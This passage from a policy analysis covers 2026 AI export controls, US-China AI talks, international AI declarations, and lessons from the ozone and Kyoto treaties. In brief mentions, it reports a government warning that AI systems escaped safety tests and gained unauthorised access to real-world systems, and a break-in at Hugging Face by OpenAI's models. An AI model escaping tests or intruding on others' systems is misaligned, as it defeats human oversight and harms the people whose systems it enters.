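The cut-off also conflicted with Washington's effort to sell American AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump created the American AI exports programme, which bundles infrastructure, tools and models into ready-to-use systems that allies can buy. Companies in the programme get faster export licence reviews, priority for federal credit, and help from American officials in dealing with foreign governments. Applications closed on 30 June 2026, the day the controls on Anthropic ended. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*) that suddenly cutting off foreign users from America's best models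 showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. A White House spokesman defended the order as an effort to balance innovation and national security.

Pax Silica, the diplomatic counterpart to the export controls, is an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025. By late June 2026 the members also included India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines, Norway, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Greece and the EU, according to Start Magazine. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama joined in June. Taiwan, which makes the chips, supports the principles through a separate joint statement. ITIF (2026), an American technology-policy think tank, counted 25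 signatories by August.

Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration, and its members have moved away from binding duties on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a text under the initiative that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The text frames AI policy in terms of competitiveness, and it has more signatories than Pax Silica itself.

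In November ten members went further with the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). No EU country signed. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain.

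Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee that the United States will trust a country with chips. Singapore is a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but in the same month BIS listed it among five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and required licences for its chips.

### Leverage against distrust

Defenders of the controls can point to quick results. Ten days after a voluntary order on testing, one letter led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and promise early government access, and OpenAI soon limited a release. Chip controls work more slowly, but they seem to constrain Chinese developers. If good Chinese chips were plentiful, those developers would have little reason to rent American ones abroad, and BIS would have had little reason to write the November rule. Control over chips could also help with verification, because inspectors can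 count and locate them.

The controls also give Washington bargaining power over the EU, which depends heavily on American chips and models. The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June, while Europeans were still barred from using Fable 5. France, which had called the initiative colonisation, dropped its objections after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American chip controls, such as those on the machines that the Dutch company ASML sells to chipmakers. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, also wanted guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, but Reiners reports that he did not get even an informal promise.

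But Washington has made little use of this power to promote AI safety. It loosened restrictions on chip sales to China in 2025 to protect Nvidia's market share, with no Chinese safety commitment in prospect, and the two countries' 2026 safety talks did not cover chips. At the G7 summit in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested privileged access to frontier models for "trusted partners". CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that the United States could grant or remove such access at will.

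Opponents argue that controls push others to learn to do without American technology. The Trump administration accepted this argument when it cited Huawei as a reason to sell more chips to China. CEPA concludes that chip controls have underdelivered because China found other ways to get compute and train capable models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the June restrictions helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia, and that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. Many of these models have open weights, so a European company can run one on its own machines without needing any foreign government's permission.

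Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance in 2013, sees the aftermath of those leaks as a precedent for the embargo. In Kerry (2026), *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, he recalls that the leaks led Europeans to look for alternatives to American technology, and that distrust lasted even after the Obama administration reformed its practices. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry also counts 46 countries with some 135 publicly funded sovereign AI projects in 2026. Many of these projects must predate the June embargo, so the count reflects an existing ambition and is little evidence of the embargo's effect.

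For chips, both views are partly right. The controls slow Chinese developers now but give them a reason to replace American chips later, so Washington could probably get more for them in a negotiation now than later. For models, the distrust argument is stronger. The June order stopped a technique that weaker models could already reproduce, and it showed every foreign customer that access could end on a Friday evening without notice. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist on AI policy, told Axios that the order could be a one-off, but the government has not ruled out doing it again.

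Frequent changes in US export policy make one kind of safety agreement harder to reach. Stauffacher's proposal would offer countries access to AI in return for accepting limits, but a country would need to believe the access will last before giving up its own frontier ambitions. Since January 2025 the United States has issued a worldwide chip rule, abandoned it, loosened restrictions on chip sales to China, tightened rules on chip rentals, and cut off and then restored access to two models, all by executive decision. The promise of access would have to bind the United States as firmly as the limits bind other countries.

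## The 2026 talks and declarations on frontier AI

The United States and China discussed AI risks at three summits in 2026, and the United States kept its chip controls off the agenda of the most productive one. Other governments founded new institutions and published declarations. None of these texts requires a country to limit or test a frontier model.

### The United States and China, from Beijing to Shenzhen

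The two governments had already agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and they met in Geneva six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a Sandia National Laboratories report, calls the results modest. It rates the November 2024 statement, in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons, as the most significant. The talks lapsed after that.

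President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, where he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The White House left AI out of its list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which covers new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm exports. The two sides signed nothing on AI, and by mid-September the American chips licensed for sale to China were still not reaching the country, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

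At the next round, on 20 September in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He told reporters he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. He presented the idea as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen (for an account of the meeting, see Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although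 they had already held a round in Geneva.

Trump publicly attacked international rules that week. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He added that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice). Hours later, standing next to him, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, concluded that Trump's public posture and private diplomacy were not fully consistent.

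The Washington summit produced the year's only AI agreement that appears in both U.S. and Chinese government texts. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese release in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) agree on the main points. The two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meet for the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

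Outside that core, each government claimed things that the other left out. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese release calls it AI throughout. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported that, according to Foreign Minister Wang Yi, the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, but neither government's list of outcomes includes that promise.

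Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The channel could still be useful, because a prompt warning would help the other side tell a company's accident from a government's attack. It would do much less to expose cheating on a future agreement, because each government chooses what to report. A state that was secretly breaking a limit on training would not report it, so the channel would not shorten the detection lag.

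Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, Bessent said the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, the same day a new American rule on chips in overseas data centres took effect.

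The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither testing methods nor the incident channel. It reports that Xi wanted the two countries to strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

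The next day Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other major military action. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

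BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement to establish guardrails for managing AI safety, and said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. BigGo is a news aggregator, and neither Xinhua nor Bessent used the phrase "minimum guardrails", which may loosely describe the understanding on military AI. Until one of the governments publishes a text, the report is weak evidence that they agreed on any rule for frontier models.

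### China's position

Chinese leaders talk about AI risk more readily than Trump does, but they are just as determined to control their own technology. Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that China must become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips and basic software. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 percent of potential users to have AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The state also finances chipmakers directly through its national chip fund, whose third phase, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

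Chinese companies seem to be acting on this policy. Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that they had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best American chip they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thinks they are many years behind. He has reasons to say so, but one would expect few orders if Beijing preferred slower Chinese chips to dependence on American ones.

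Beijing does not object to binding AI rules as such. Since 2023 it has required providers of public generative AI services to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment. But it writes these rules itself, and Wang Yi put sovereignty at the centre of relations with Washington. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said that "respect" between the countries includes respect for each other's sovereignty and development path, and that "fairness" means not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". Beijing would probably apply that second standard to any agreement on frontier AI, and a training cap that froze the current American lead would not meet it.

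Each side can also read the other's interest in safety as a sign of weakness or a trick. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. Trump, meanwhile, says that slowing down would help China catch up.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. In July 2026, at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. No major Western democracy has joined. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) interpret the organisation as a sign that China wants to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on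 innovation, probably headquartered in Shanghai. They pitch it to developing countries as a way to share in AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. States can sign a binding agreement to found such a body without accepting any limit on the models they train.

The pitch addresses a real grievance. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Pakistan, a founding member, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as a thinly veiled reference to American chip controls. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the same meeting that when his team tried to defend itself against the summer's break-in by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on closed American models blocked the work, so the team used an open model from China. These statements already give some support to Stauffacher's expectation that most countries will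 reject a regime that looks like an attempt to stop them from catching up.

### What the other governments signed

The United Nations talks had the widest attendance but the weakest mandate. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A panel of 40 scientists presented a first report in Geneva but made no policy recommendations, because its chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

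The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first.

A smaller group of governments asked for much more. On 22 September, the day Trump spoke at the General Assembly, leaders and ministers from 21 countries published a joint call with the European Commission. The signatories include Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They warned that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They want companies to run mandatory tests before launching models and to give qualified outside experts enough access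 to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would consider founding an international body that could write standards, check compliance, and call governments together once AI reaches capability levels fixed in advance.

The call is a statement that does not bind its signatories. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign it.

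Seven weeks later, France had its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November together with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China again stayed out, as did Google and Meta. Unlike the September call, the Paris Call was signed by companies that train frontier models. It got those signatures with softer wording on testing, which 21 governments had wanted to make mandatory.

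On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He has no power to make them negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December. His successor will inherit the deadline, and the New York session of the Dialogue is the obvious place to start.

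Governments had already written one treaty on AI, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. Parties must ensure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess the risks of AI systems, and provide remedies for people whose rights are violated.

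The convention's exemptions cover most of what matters for frontier AI. A party may either apply the convention's duties to private companies or address the risks by other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. If a model broke out of a laboratory's safety test, the convention might apply, but a state could easily argue that it does not.

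The convention also has no penalties, and a party can leave with about three months' notice. It enters into force after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. In September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, it had not reached that threshold. Parliaments are often slow, so the delay alone does not show that governments had second thoughts. But if states take this long to ratify a treaty with so many exemptions, a stricter one would probably take longer.

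| Text | Who signed | Who stayed out | What it provides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | United States, EU, United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and others | China, India | Human rights duties, mainly for public authorities | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | No signatures; all 193 UN members took part | Nobody | Discussion, with one more session in 2027 | None |
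| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries | United States and other major Western democracies | Cooperation on AI development and access | Founding agreement for an organisation |
| Call by 21 countries, September 2026 | Leaders from Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and others, and the European Commission | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan, India | Mandatory testing, incident reports, possibly an oversight body | None |
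| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Outside testing "where appropriate", incident alerts | None |

Governments often sign texts that promote competing aims. Six countries that signed the September call for mandatory testing (Australia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Singapore) also belong to Pax Silica, and so does the EU. Pax Silica's pro-growth statement of June has 35 signatories, far more than the September call.

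### The G20 in Miami and in Britain

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that the tariff truce and some $30 billion in tariff reductions are on the agenda, and AI may get little time. Britain takes over the G20 presidency afterwards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement.

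The G20 suits that purpose in that all six major powers missing from the September call are members. But it issues communiqués by consensus, so any government that dislikes the text can weaken it. The British plan also doesn't specify what kind of agreement Burnham has in mind. His government may have refused to sign the September call to stay neutral as a broker, or because it does not want mandatory testing either.

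### Crowding out or lack of verification?

The American refusal to join common rules is the clearest support for the crowding-out claim. Trump said that regulation could hamper innovation and that a slowdown would help China. Refusing to sign in order to protect a lead is one of the things the claim predicts. However, he might well reject international rules even without a Chinese rival, since he also dislikes regulation at home. His domestic record doesn't show whether he would, because a federal testing law would also slow American companies relative to Chinese ones.

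China's conduct fits the claim less well. Xi badly wanted looser chip controls in September, and American negotiators refused to discuss them. Beijing still accepted the safety dialogue and the incident channel, which it would have refused if it had made safety talks depend on trade concessions. It gave up little, since the channel commits China to nothing precise. A request to inspect Chinese data centres would be a much harder test of the same policy.

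The behaviour of countries outside the two leaders partly supports the rival claim that dependence makes states want common rules. Most of the known signatories of the September call have no frontier developer to protect. Yet governments as a group told the UN that they wanted capacity first, and more countries joined China's organisation, which offers access, than signed the call for oversight. Dependent states seem to want both access and oversight, and the poorer ones may want access more.

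France and Britain fall in between. Mistral is headquartered in France and Google DeepMind in Britain, and neither country signed the call for mandatory testing. This fits Stauffacher's argument that the closer a country is to the frontier, the more it loses from such rules. Japan and India did not sign either, which the argument explains less well. None of the four countries has made its reasons public.

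The signatories have little frontier AI of their own to restrain. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. A duty that bound every other country would cover at most about a tenth of that computing power. The signatories' strongest source of influence is access to their markets, which American companies want and which the EU already uses to regulate those companies' models.

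Lack of verification could also explain much of the American and Chinese caution. Fearon expects governments that cannot enforce a deal to discuss monitoring or sign something vague, and a channel with no definition of an incident fits that description even if neither side cares about sovereignty. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with narrow agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts, which require the least of them.

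## The ozone treaty and the Kyoto climate treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions. In both negotiations, governments feared that their companies would lose business to foreign rivals. The Montreal Protocol has held for almost four decades. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada withdrew from it.

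### How American and European producers came to agree

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. An executive at DuPont, the American company that made more CFCs than any other, told a Senate panel that there was no concrete evidence for this. But the warning led American consumers to cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most sprays.

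European governments did not follow the United States. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), recounts that they considered the science speculative and feared losing tens of thousands of jobs. CFC exports earned Britain much foreign currency, and the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. Europe soon overtook the United States as a source of CFCs. When the United States proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays in 1983, it was asking Europeans to bear a cost American companies had already paid. European leaders accused the Americans of "scare-mongering".

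DuPont reversed its position in 1986 and supported international limits on CFCs. Sunstein says the reasons remain unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company had its reputation to consider after scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. American producers had also made progress on safe substitutes and probably expected to outsell foreign competitors. DuPont warned that an agreement had to include as many countries as possible, or production would move to those that stayed out. The Europeans suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret and that Washington was using concern for the ozone layer to help them.

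The Reagan administration was divided over CFC controls until its Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths would far exceed the cost of the controls. The United States then asked for a 95 percent cut in CFCs, while the European Community wanted only a freeze. In September 1987 they settled on a 50 percent cut.

### What gave each state a reason to join

The treaty required industrial countries to halve their CFCs by 1998 and to freeze halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The cuts were permanent, and the parties could tighten them later, so a chemical company could count on a growing market for substitutes. That market mattered most to states with large chemical industries. By 1990 ICI saw the same opportunity that DuPont had, and the European Community now pressed for a clear timetable. That year the parties agreed to eliminate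 CFCs by 2000.

The treaty also limited each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a government could not meet its target by closing its own factories and importing instead.

The ozone treaty made it costly to stay out by banning trade with non-parties. The original text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, gave parties one year after the treaty took effect to stop importing CFCs from non-parties. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export them to non-parties either. Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that outsiders believed the threat because the parties had a selfish reason to carry it out, though they never had to. Without a ban, factories would have moved to non-parties and undone the parties' own cuts. The negotiators had also planned to ban products made with CFCs even if they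 no longer contained any, but the parties dropped the idea after experts found it impracticable.

Developing countries had more reason to hesitate. China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the global population had produced over 90 percent of the world's CFCs. The treaty therefore let developing countries increase their use up to a fixed level for ten years, then gave them another ten years to halve it. This only postponed the cost of joining, and some of these countries expected little in return because the skin cancer risk falls mainly on light-skinned people.

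In 1990 the parties to the ozone treaty added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' compliance costs. Sunstein puts its initial size at $400 million, and Barrett reports that contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. After 1990 a poor country that stayed out gave up both its supplies of ozone-depleting chemicals from the parties and the money to switch to substitutes.

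### Illegal CFC-11 and its discovery

Every country had to stop producing CFCs by 2010, and governments reported that they had. The most serious known violation began soon afterwards. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used air samples from remote stations to show that concentrations of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, fell only half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, from the 2002–2012 average of 54,000 tonnes.

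Ruling out other explanations took time. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have accounted for up to half of the apparent increase. Old foam also leaks CFC-11, but the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years to fit the data. The decisive evidence came from air reaching Hawaii from eastern Asia. After 2012, samples with more industrial pollution also had more CFC-11. The team concluded that someone was making the gas without reporting it.

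Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from one station in South Korea and one in Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest because too few stations elsewhere were close enough to likely sources.

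China's environment ministry disputed the findings, but it agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties for companies that made the gas, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. NOAA (2021), the American agency whose scientists had found the increase, reported that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019, returning to their pre-2012 level of 52,000 tonnes. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, less than before the violation. But foam made during the violation may hold up to 112,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11, which will leak out over the coming decades.

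The detection lag was therefore a little over five years, and it took another year to locate part of the source. In the repeated game described earlier, with one round a year and no penalty beyond the end of cooperation, a five-year lag would deter cheating only if each state valued next year at least 87 percent as much as this year. The real case turned out better than one would expect from that figure, probably because the Chinese government had little to gain from the violation. Small foam factories were using CFC-11 because it was cheap. Once foreign scientists had published the evidence, Beijing could stop the factories with little loss to itself, and the other parties did not need to threaten it with trade restrictions. A government cheating on purpose would have had more reason to resist.

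Official production reports showed almost none of the gas being made, so they were useless for finding the violation. Scientists discovered it only because they could measure the gas from outside the country that released it. That capacity is now under threat. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

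### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many of the gases that the Montreal Protocol phased out. They do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016 to reduce them as well.

The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022. Many supporters argued that joining would help American companies compete. Companies such as Honeywell and Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, were leaders in the next generation of refrigerants, and joining would give them a larger market abroad. If the United States stayed out, parties to the amendment could not trade HFCs with it from 2033. Congress had already ordered a similar cut at home in 2020, so ratification required few further changes from American industry. Rivalry with China was still part of the debate, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 to have the State Department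 seek an end to China's status as a developing country under the treaty.

By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. But in November 2026 the parties agreed to put $695 million into the Multilateral Fund, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), while their own expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica. This gap is worrying if the fund was as important to holding the treaty together as Barrett thinks.

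### The Kyoto Protocol

The United States was the first industrial country to ratify the United Nations climate convention of 1992, which set no binding limits on emissions. After negotiators began to draft such limits, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution in July 1997 by 95 votes to 0. The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind the United States without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The senators warned of job losses and "trade disadvantages".

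Five months later, in Kyoto, American negotiators accepted a treaty that failed this test. It required industrial countries to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The American target was a 7 percent cut, and developing countries had no targets. The Clinton administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it because it "exempts 80% of the world", including China and India, and would harm the economy.

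Bush's objection to the exemption cannot be the whole explanation. As Sunstein observes, the Senate had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, even though it did not bind developing countries on the same schedule as rich ones either. But Montreal eventually required developing countries to reach the same end point, while Kyoto set none for them. China was also already the second-largest emitter of greenhouse gases, so American senators could easily imagine factories moving there.

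The treaty required little of many other parties. Russia could emit as much as in 1990, although its economy had collapsed and its emissions had already fallen by 30 percent, and it could sell its unused allowances to countries that needed more. Germany's emissions had dropped after reunification, when much of East German industry closed. After the United States left, Canada and Japan obtained generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and soil before they ratified, which kept them in the treaty but weakened it.

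Kyoto did include a penalty. A country that exceeded its limit in the first period had to make up the excess in the next one and cut a further 30 percent of that amount. Barrett shows that this could not work because the country had to agree to its next limit, so it could demand one generous enough to cancel the penalty, or refuse to take part. The other parties could also bar the offender from trading allowances, but doing so would hurt their own buyers or sellers. Neither measure was binding, because the treaty allowed binding penalties only through an amendment, which each party could decline to ratify.

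Canada had promised under Kyoto to cut its emissions by 6 percent. Barrett noted in a pamphlet for Policy Exchange (2009), a London think tank, that Canada's emissions up to 2006 were 28 percent above the target and that the government had given up on meeting it. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it would withdraw. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars in foreign emission credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later. Canada faced some criticism, but no country punished it.

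In 2007 Sunstein thought it highly likely that most EU members would miss their targets, but all the remaining parties with targets complied, although nine had to buy credits from others. The financial crisis of 2008 had lowered emissions, and surplus allowances from Eastern Europe were cheap. By the definition used here the treaty still did not hold, because the largest emitter of the time never joined and a major party left when keeping its promise became expensive.

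### Costs and benefits

Sunstein argues that expected domestic costs and benefits explain most of the difference between the two treaties. For Montreal, he uses US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates taken from Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*. For Kyoto, he relies on the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Estimates for the United States | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
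|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net result if all parties comply | +3,554 | −313 |
| Net result if only the United States acts | +1,352 | −325 |

Sunstein estimates that Montreal brings the world a net gain of about $900 billion between 1987 and 2060, again building on figures in Barrett's book. He estimates that Kyoto brings a worldwide net loss of $119 billion to $242 billion, depending on how one counts the income that Eastern European countries earn from selling allowances.

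These numbers are rough. The EPA counted skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165 and gave future lives nearly the same weight as present ones, and Sunstein admits that the agency may have wanted the agreement to look good. He also accepts that giving more weight to the future would make the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases much larger. The estimated cost of Kyoto to the United States ranged from $91 billion, if all countries could trade allowances, to $852 billion with no trading. But even the lowest cost is more than seven times the estimated benefit. Sunstein's claim also depends only on what American officials and senators believed at the time, and the votes suggest they believed something like these figures.

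The table indicates that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs alone, but in the EPA's longer projections the Montreal treaty still makes a large difference. Barrett would count a treaty that changed little as a failure. By 2050, the ozone layer would have been 10.4 percent thinner with American action alone, against 1.9 percent with the treaty. By 2100, the loss would have been 49 percent with American action alone and 1.2 percent with the treaty. Without the treaty, developing countries would have been producing most of the CFCs by then, undoing the benefit of the American cuts.

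### Was ozone the easier problem?

Many people argue that Montreal succeeded because of the nature of the problem and that the treaty contributed little. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and were also best placed to make the replacements, whereas greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, farms, steelworks and almost every other part of the economy. Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, raised this objection to Sunstein's comparison, arguing that climate change involves a much broader set of activities and calls for far more varied measures. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions for protecting ozone "unusually favourable".

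He nevertheless thinks the task only looks easy in hindsight. The European Community opposed deep cuts until the last months of the negotiations. Nobody had a full set of substitutes in 1987, and they turned out cheaper than expected partly because the treaty guaranteed a market for them. Low costs can explain why the United States wanted an agreement, but not why India joined. India gained little from a thicker ozone layer and had little reason to join until the fund paid its costs.

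HFCs offer a better comparison, because both treaties have covered them. Kyoto put HFCs under the same emissions limit as carbon dioxide and let rich countries earn credits by paying for cuts in developing ones. Most of the early credits came from destroying HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture. Barrett cites an estimate that destroying it could have cost less than €100 million, while the credits cost €4.6 billion more. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, so they had a reason to make more refrigerant. Under the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty, with fixed schedules, direct funding and a future trade ban, world HFC production has begun to fall.

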